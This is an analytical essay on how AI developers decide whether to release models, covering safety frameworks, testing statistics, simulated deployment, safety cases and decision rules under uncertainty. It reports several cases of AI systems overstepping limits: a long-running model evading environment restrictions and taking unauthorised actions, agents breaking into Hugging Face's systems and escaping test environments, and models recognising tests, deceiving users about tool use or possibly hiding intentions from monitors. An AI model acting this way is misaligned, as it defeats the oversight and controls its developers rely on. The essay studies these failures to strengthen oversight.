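# Deployment gates that can refuse: how AI developers decide not to release a model

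## What is a deployment gate, and what makes its refusal credible?

A deployment gate is a decision point, with stated criteria and a named decision-maker, that an AI model must pass before its developer releases it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, began setting up these gates in 2023. They worried that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or might escape its developer's control. Most publish their rules in a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards or a halt.

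In a recent case, OpenAI concluded in early August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before it was certain, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra. On August 18, it announced that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met those rules (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, the company judged on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with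 stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first official doubt. The gate may have worked, with OpenAI acting on inconclusive evidence, improving the safeguards, and releasing the model once they were good enough. Or OpenAI may have been going to release Astra regardless, and the gate only affected the timing. Either would produce a pause, better safeguards and a release, so the dates can't show which happened. That requires knowing how the gate works and who controls it.

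### The parts of a gate

Some deployment criteria are numerical. xAI accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark and its dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of honesty, is below 1 in 2. The second threshold is precise but very lax. Both figures appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Other criteria require judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level, one step below Critical, until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and two competent people could disagree about when that is. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a British government recommendation that developers prevent such disagreement by writing thresholds so that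 several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

The evidence comes mostly from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and from red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. Capability evaluations can easily underestimate a model, because testers may miss the prompt or tool that would produce a dangerous result. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. One remedy is to add a safety margin to the criteria, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave this margin out.

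At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without publicly identifying who that is.

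A gate's default, which is what happens to the model if nobody decides or the evidence is inconclusive, is easy to overlook. Under the rule "if tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, add safeguards", a model is released whenever the tests show nothing, even if that is because the tests are bad. The same model is held back if the rule is "release only after the committee has found the risk acceptable". Google DeepMind combines the two. Once a model has reached one of its thresholds, external release requires an approved safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), but the company needs positive evidence to establish that the model has reached the threshold. Magic, a developer of coding models, chose the opposite default. If its models pass certain general benchmarks before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities,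 it halts development until the tests exist. OpenAI applies a similar default when it monitors individual training runs. When the monitoring system raises an alarm of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the run.

### Three outcomes and two errors

At a deployment gate, the developer can release the model, refuse to release it, or hold it. A hold means the evidence is inconclusive, and the model stays unreleased until there is enough evidence to decide.

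A deployment gate can make two kinds of error: a false pass, which releases a model that is not safe enough, and a false block, which withholds one that is. A hold can also be a false block while it lasts, which delays the model's benefits. For example, OpenAI argued in August 2026 that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do, and a model on hold helps very few defenders. With the same evidence, stricter criteria reduce false passes but increase false blocks, so only better evidence can reduce both.

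A refusal and a hold look the same from outside because the model doesn't pass the gate in either case. After a refusal, staff stop trying to get that model through, whereas during a hold they keep trying, and the commercial reasons to finish keep growing.

A gate whose only outcomes are "ship" and "not yet" can delay a release but cannot refuse it, however strict each verdict is. Standard risk management, as summarized by Ziosi and colleagues, comes close to this. The developer assesses the risk, mitigates it if it is unacceptable, and repeats both steps until the risk is acceptable, then releases the model. Each round gives the model another chance to pass, because the safeguards have improved or because a test happened to come out well. Regulators' guidance does mention halting deployment or recalling a model as alternatives to further mitigation, but a developer also needs a rule for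 when to give up on mitigation and take one of them.

A fair defence of the loop is that engineers repair things that fail inspection, and a model with new safeguards is arguably a new system that deserves its own test. Banning second attempts would wrongly block many models and give developers a reason to test less rigorously the first time. I think this defence succeeds only if the retest is as demanding as the first test and the developer has fixed in advance how many attempts, or how much time, a model gets. Otherwise, a developer that says "not yet" is in effect predicting release. Developers do sometimes end the loop without releasing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

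### Two senses of "credible"

A credible refusal is a "no" that the gate would probably give to an unsafe model and that the developer can be expected to obey. That definition contains a statistical claim and a strategic one. The statistical claim concerns the tests and criteria: given a model that is not safe enough, how likely is a "no"? The strategic claim concerns the company: given a "no", how likely is it to comply, when compliance may cost a product launch and let a competitor go first? If the developer releases everything that passes, the chance of stopping an unsafe model is the product of the two:

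$$P(\text{unreleased} \mid \text{unsafe}) = P(\text{no} \mid \text{unsafe}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{no, unsafe})$$

Here "no" means either a refusal or a hold. As a hypothetical example, if a gate catches 90 of every 100 unsafe models and the developer follows its "no" half the time, 45 of the 100 stay unreleased. Perfect tests would raise that number only to 50.

Evidence on the first factor comes from testing the tests themselves, for example on a model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. Evidence on the second comes from who can overrule the gate, what they would lose by accepting a "no", and whether they have accepted such a loss before. The factors are not independent. A developer that does not want to obey a "no" can write criteria that never produce one, and its perfect record of compliance would not show that it would obey one. Staff who have seen many false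 blocks will also probably take the next "no" less seriously.

Astra offers some evidence on the strategic side. OpenAI reported that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. A company that accepts the losses from a hold is somewhat more likely to accept those from a refusal, but it loses much less from a hold that ends in a release. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may well have had good reasons, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But if a developer can revise its rules while deciding whether to release a model, it is mainly the developer's own restraint that makes the rules binding.

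### From if-then commitments to safety frameworks

Most of these rules are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and if they are not, development or deployment stops. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from the same year, likewise recommended that developers specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to mitigations at each, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations are missing. OpenAI's framework followed in December.

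The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Pistillo explains that capability serves here as a proxy for risk, because developers presume that certain abilities pose an intolerable danger without protective measures. A developer can therefore test the condition before anyone is harmed, but the threshold is only as reliable as that presumption.

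At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models, to define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable unless mitigated, and to publish frameworks for doing so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Of these, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

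| Developer | What halts | Condition | What ends the halt, in the clauses METR quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | Neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim measures are ready | Safeguards that meet the standard; in the security case, deletion of the model |
| OpenAI | Both | Safeguards do not sufficiently minimize the risk; for development, a Critical model without specified safeguards | A decision by the chief executive or a delegate; for development, specified safeguards |
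| Google DeepMind | Both | Risk above an acceptable level | Adequate mitigations and security |
| Meta | Both | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario (no release); unique ability to enable one (no development) | Mitigations that lower the risk |
| Microsoft | Both | A risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Better mitigation practices |
| G42 | Both | Safeguards (for development, security) below the required level | None given |
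| Amazon | Deployment | Safeguards too weak for a model at a critical threshold | Additional safeguards |
| xAI | Deployment | Benchmark scores over the limit | Scores under the limit |
| Naver | Deployment | Safeguards without proven effect | Proof that they work |
| Magic | Development | No adequate tests for dangerous capabilities | Adequate tests |
| NVIDIA | Development | "When necessary" | None given |
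| Cohere | Neither | | |

This count uses a loose standard. It includes NVIDIA for mentioning mechanisms to pause development, though NVIDIA doesn't say when a pause would be necessary. It includes Google DeepMind for a list of examples of acceptable risk, from which a reader has to infer the halt. More importantly, the last column shows that most halts end as soon as the safeguards improve, so they are delays rather than permanent refusals. The one clear exception is Anthropic's provision for deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since nobody can retest a deleted model. The table describes the policies at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since changed its commitment to pause, and OpenAI has added a second document tied to legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the first.

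### Gates before release

External deployment makes a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, and it can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model needs to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or forgo the release. Internal deployment is a large step because the model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,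 from September, OpenAI also proposed an earlier gate, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The best argument for a separate internal gate comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions on its environment and took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited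 access. OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment. For the public it was one, because the failures came to light while few people had access, but the internal gate had passed a model that it should have stopped.

Outsiders have little information for judging such gates. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how they make those decisions than about external releases. The frameworks also cover internal use unevenly. Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment if a model has reached its threshold for automating machine-learning research. For its misuse thresholds, it requires one only before external deployment. A company could therefore refuse to release a model and still use it to write its own code. The refusal would prevent customers from misusing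 the model but would not reduce the risks from its work inside the company.

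## How much evidence does it take to show that a model is safe enough?

OpenAI's tests did not reveal what its long-running model would do once staff began using it. The tests had found no evidence of danger, but that is much weaker than evidence that the model was safe. Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have failed it, so a developer learns nothing about safety from passing any number of tests that an unsafe model would also pass.

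### Where the burden of proof lies

Statisticians start a test with a null hypothesis, a claim that they reject only if the data would be very unlikely (usually a probability below 5%) if the claim were true. A deployment gate can start from "this model is safe enough" or from "this model is not safe enough", and whoever wants to overturn the starting claim has to supply the evidence.

Suppose a developer tolerates failures in at most 1% of uses and has time for 30 tests. If it presumes the model is safe enough, it needs at least two failures to reject that presumption, because a single failure in 30 tests would be unremarkable at a 1% failure rate. A model that fails 3% of the time then has a 77% chance of passing. If the developer instead presumes the model is not safe enough, even 30 tests without a failure are too few to pass it, because a model with a 1% failure rate would have a 74%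 chance of the same result. Under that presumption, no model can pass until the developer has run about 300 tests.

Starting from the assumption that a model is safe enough caps false blocks at 5% but does not limit false passes. Fewer tests make release more likely, so a developer in a hurry gains by testing less. Starting from the assumption that the model is not safe enough caps false passes, and the developer has to provide evidence of safety before release. This also causes more false blocks. If the gate requires 300 tests without a failure, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being blocked.

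Starting from "not safe enough" also has a limit, because nobody can show that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, and a gate that required this would block every release. The safety claim has to include a rate of harm, or some other standard that evidence could in principle meet. Starting from "safe enough" is sensible for minor errors that the developer can fix after release, such as bad restaurant advice, but not for a model that might help someone spread a disease. Some frameworks use both starting points. Google DeepMind, for example, in effect assumes that models are safe enough below its thresholds and not safe enough above them.

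### The rule of three

The figure of 300 tests comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails any one test, and assume that the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

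When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

These numbers assume that the model passes every test. If it fails once, testers need about 475 tests, rather than 300, to support the same 1% bound.

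The probability that a model is safe enough also depends on how many candidate models are unsafe to begin with, so it is not the same as the 95%, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that unsafe models fail 1% of the time and safe ones almost never do. About 5% of the unsafe models will pass all 300 tests. If half of all candidates are unsafe, about 5% of the models that pass will be unsafe. If nine in ten candidates are unsafe, that share rises to 31%, even though the tests and their results are the same.

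Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at the level that life-critical software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers find and fix over time, still require excessive testing.

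Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly called the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) partly disagreed, showing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The two positions are compatible because how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends heavily on how rare the failure has to be.

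Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Developers can feasibly establish a bound of 1 in 100,000 for failures that an automated grader can recognise. This is much harder if an expert has to judge every answer, for instance to decide whether a laboratory protocol would work.

Testers can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1 dangerous request in 100 would then together let through only 1 in 10,000, and testers could check each filter with a few hundred tests. Fault-tolerant software relies on the same assumption about separately written versions of a program, and Butler and Finelli extended their conclusion to such software. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers that screen for misuse, and later detection of abusive accounts.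 A request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool a classifier, and attackers will look for such requests. Testers therefore have to attack all the layers together, which again takes a large number of tests.

### Errors that more tests do not cure

The rule of three accounts only for chance in sampling. If the tests differ from real use, running more of them gives a tighter bound on the failure rate in testing, which may differ from the rate in real use.

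One difference is that a model's abilities depend on its context, prompts, and the tools and systems that people connect to it, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Testers measure a few of these configurations, and users build many more. Another difference is that attackers don't behave like a random sample. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, although other safeguards might still stop them. A real attacker can also reuse and share a jailbreak that works.

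Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that the model has. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version of that policy, argues that no small team can elicit everything that internet users will elicit after release. It advises setting thresholds on the assumption that others will go further than the testers did. Missed abilities make a model look less capable than it is, but the developer doesn't know by how much. It could estimate the gap by checking how much more users got out of earlier models than its own testers had, but the gap may be different for a new model.

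Some models recognise a test and behave differently in it. A hypothetical model might recognise 99% of its tests and behave perfectly in those. If it passes 300 tests, only three provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Three passes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63% in that situation. Running 3,000 tests instead would help a little, but making the tests harder to recognise would help far more.

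### Simulating a deployment

Developers can make tests realistic by building them from what users have actually asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale attempt at this by OpenAI researchers. They took conversations with a model that was already public, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted the known kinds to predict a rate for each. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions.

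The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving users about tool use. It mainly compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts from OpenAI's existing safety tests, all of which had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Using the difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7, which is close to guessing. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

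The forecasts did less well in the main preregistered test. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would be more accurate than a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and the overall result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which favours the naive forecast. Of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. It was also more accurate than the difficult prompts in a second registered comparison (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating that result as confirmation.

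The largest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

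Developers could use these forecasts in a gate if they left a margin for error, but the calculator example shows that the margin is hard to choose. Suppose the limit were 10 cases per 100,000. A cautious developer that expected forecasts to be up to five times too low would require a forecast below 2. Calculator hacking was forecast at 1.7, so it would have passed even though its real rate was more than three times the limit.

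The method did much better on test recognition. The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. The copies classified 99% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In conventional tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with about 0.1% in both real and simulated conversations. A model that can recognize a test when asked may still behave the same way in it, but a developer can't assume that it will.

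Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and contact other systems. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that had to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the second model received the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Realistic simulation matters for the gate before internal deployment, where the July failures occurred.

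Audits and simulations of this size still can't rule out rare harms. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 samples of real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at about 4 in a million. But they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only once it had appeared 10 times, and they allowed for as many as 10 new kinds, which raised the bound to about 29 in a million. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards. This can't help if the new model has abilities or tools that the old conversations never prompt it to use.

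Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the method using public chats. Predictions based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI now uses the simulations in its safety reviews as a "complementary signal" alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

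### How a safety case combines the evidence

A developer that has results from simulations, capability tests and red-teaming still has to decide whether they show that the model is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Whoever writes a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and keeps dividing until evidence can support each one directly.

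OpenAI's public account of Astra outlines a safety case but doesn't give a full one. Its main claim, that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe cyber harm, depends on two others: malicious users can't get the model to carry out serious attacks, and the model won't carry them out on its own. The jailbreak tests and red-teaming support the first. For the second, OpenAI built a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The test gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions provide a second layer of protection.

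Setting the argument out like this makes its weak points easier to find. Astra made no attempts in one kind of test, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate in that test. The result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a customer's network, and weaker still if Astra recognised the test. The argument also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the existing tests did not capture, and even a clear argument based on those tests would have missed them.

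The evidence in a safety case can also look more independent than it is. The monitors rely on the model's written reasoning, as do the graders that Williams and colleagues used to detect deception. The researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If that happened, the monitoring and the forecasts would become less reliable at the same time.

If a conclusion depends on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. A reader who finds each step of a long argument convincing can therefore easily be too confident in its conclusion. Separate arguments for the same conclusion strengthen the case if they don't share a hidden assumption, because only one of them has to be sound.

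In its September 2026 guidelines for training, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft engineer can use decades of experience with similar parts, but an AI developer may not be able to rely on what it learned from last year's model.

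The person who writes a safety case naturally wants to reach a favourable conclusion, and the guidelines include a remedy for this. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different member of the team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond, and senior leaders then review the case. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI plans to pause all the training runs that depend on it. This condition is useful because a one-time approval would stay in force even after the facts behind it had changed. How well the dissent works will depend on whether its author can annoy the people who want the run to continue without being penalised for it.

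### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have sometimes tightened safeguards without establishing that a model was dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections than any of its earlier models had needed. The threshold for ASL-3 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but its tests were no longer enough to rule that out, as they had been for every earlier model. The company added classifiers that block dangerous weapons-related answers in real time and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

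At the threshold, Anthropic in effect assumed that the model had the dangerous ability and asked whether the evidence showed otherwise. This is a good choice for biological weapons, since testers can't let anyone build one to see whether the model helps. They have to rely on substitutes such as knowledge questions and planning exercises, and high scores on those can suggest that the model is dangerous without proving it. The precaution was a relatively small burden for Anthropic because the safeguards were ready and it could release the model with them. A developer whose safeguards were a year away would face a much harder decision on the same evidence.

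OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. After a few days of tests and expert assessment, the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It began restricting Astra's network and tool access, paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown.

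Successful attacks can confirm that a model has an ability like this, but failed attacks hardly rule it out. Astra's later results were mostly successes. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These successes establish the ability on the systems that OpenAI tried. The threshold requires it on "many" critical systems, and concluding that Astra's ability extended that far was still a judgement, though a reasonable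 one.

The caution proved justified, since the model that OpenAI could not clear in August met the threshold in September. Waiting for proof would have meant running Astra for weeks under weaker controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, raised a different objection, that the caution might have come too late. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered for the tests. Collecting more evidence about a model with strong cyber skills is risky if the developer can't contain the model, so some of the safeguards need to be in place before testing starts.

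In both decisions, the "cannot rule out" standard determined which safeguards the model needed, and release then depended on whether those safeguards were good enough. For Astra, the burden of proof was clear in the first step but much less clear in the second. OpenAI treated the model as Critical until evidence showed otherwise, but the "sufficiently minimize" standard for safeguards specifies neither a maximum failure rate nor how many clean tests are needed to support one. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities, so more release decisions will depend on whether the safeguards are good enough.

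## How should a gate decide when the evidence is inconclusive?

When the evidence about a model's safeguards is mixed, somebody has to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from being wrong. Engineers who build classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, have had a rule for this comparison for decades. A classifier can use a reject option, giving no answer when an answer is expected to do more harm than abstaining.

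### Chow's rule

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out how a machine should handle characters that poor printing made hard to tell apart. The aim was to minimize expected loss or, alternatively, the error rate for a given rejection rate. A second paper, from 1970, developed the expected-loss version, which is now named after Chow.

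Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$. For an input $x$, let $P(k \mid x)$ be the probability that the right category is $k$. If the classifier answers $k$, its expected cost is the chance that it is wrong, $1 - P(k \mid x)$. Its best answer is therefore the most probable category, and abstaining is cheaper than that answer whenever

$$1 - \max_k P(k \mid x) > c$$

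If the probabilities are right, a classifier that chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for each input also has the lowest average loss. With two categories and a loss of $c = 0.2$ for abstaining, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If $c$ is above 0.5, the classifier never abstains, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

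The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the probability is known to exceed 0.8 in this example, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, a developer only needs to know whether the estimated probability that a model is unsafe is above or below a threshold.

### Ship, hold or refuse

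A false pass usually costs far more than a false block, so a release needs a version of the rule with unequal costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is unsafe. As a hypothetical example, let a false pass cost 100, a false block 10 and a hold 2, with no cost for a correct decision. The expected costs are then:

$$\text{ship: } 100p \qquad \text{refuse: } 10(1-p) \qquad \text{hold: } 2$$

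Shipping has a lower expected loss than holding when $100p < 2$, or when $p$ is below 2%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than holding when $10(1-p) < 2$, or when $p$ is above 80%. The developer should hold the model when $p$ is between 2% and 80%.

Without a hold option, the developer would ship whenever $100p < 10(1-p)$, which is when $p$ is below about 9.1%. It would ship a model with an 8% chance of being unsafe, at an expected loss of 8, when waiting would have meant a loss of 2. It would also refuse a model with a 15% chance of being unsafe, even though that model is probably safe and a little more evidence might have shown that.

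The hold zone depends heavily on the cost of waiting:

| Cost of a hold | Ship below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 8 | 8% | 20% |
| 9 | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Once the loss from a hold exceeds about 9.1, holding is never the choice with the lowest expected loss, whatever the value of $p$. Pressure to launch can therefore stop the gate from ever choosing a hold, even if no one changes the definition of "safe" or the estimated harm of a false pass. A competitor's announcement may be enough if it increases the loss from each week of delay.

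In the table, pressure also produces more refusals, which a company in a hurry is unlikely to want. A more realistic assumption is that a rival's launch makes a false block more costly too. If a hold costs 8 and a false block costs 40, the developer still refuses only above 80%, but it ships up to 8%. The hold zone is still wide, but the company accepts four times as much risk as before. A developer can guard against this by writing the thresholds down as probabilities well before the launch date, so that anyone who wants to change them has to do so openly.

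A rule that abstains on most cases can still be the right one if errors are bad enough. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derived the two-threshold rule for unequal costs and tried it on a diabetes data set with seven combinations of costs. In four of them, abstaining was "not practicable" because the thresholds crossed. Abstaining always cost 12.5, and it was worthwhile only when a missed case of diabetes cost at least 100 and a false alarm at least 50. When those costs were highest (400 and 200), the classifier abstained on 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of those without, which cut the average loss from 40 to 26.

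### What a hold has to buy

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining and treats the decision as finished, as if someone else took over the case. A developer that holds back a model has to decide again later, and it can still get that decision wrong. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) includes this later decision in a rule for doctors, who can withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. The two thresholds separating these options depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as the benefits and risks of the treatment.

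The same correction matters for releases. Suppose the developer uses the hold to run a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, then follows the result. The expected loss from holding is 2 for the delay, plus $100 \times 0.1p$ for unsafe models that pass and $10 \times 0.05(1-p)$ for safe models that are blocked. Holding is then the best choice only when $p$ is between about 2.8% and 38%, rather than between 2% and 80%. If the test can't tell safe models from unsafe ones, holding is never the best choice, because it delays the decision without informing it.

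In a medical example from a National Academies chapter, a patient's probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and still 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way. By the same reasoning, a red-teaming exercise that could move $p$ only from 30% to 20% or 45% is not a good reason for a hold. With the costs above, the developer should refuse the model after either result unless it has a better test to run.

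### Coverage and risk

All of this assumes that someone can measure the harm from errors and the harm from abstentions on one scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that this is difficult when the two have different physical units. It is especially hard for a developer, who has to compare possible deaths with lost revenue.

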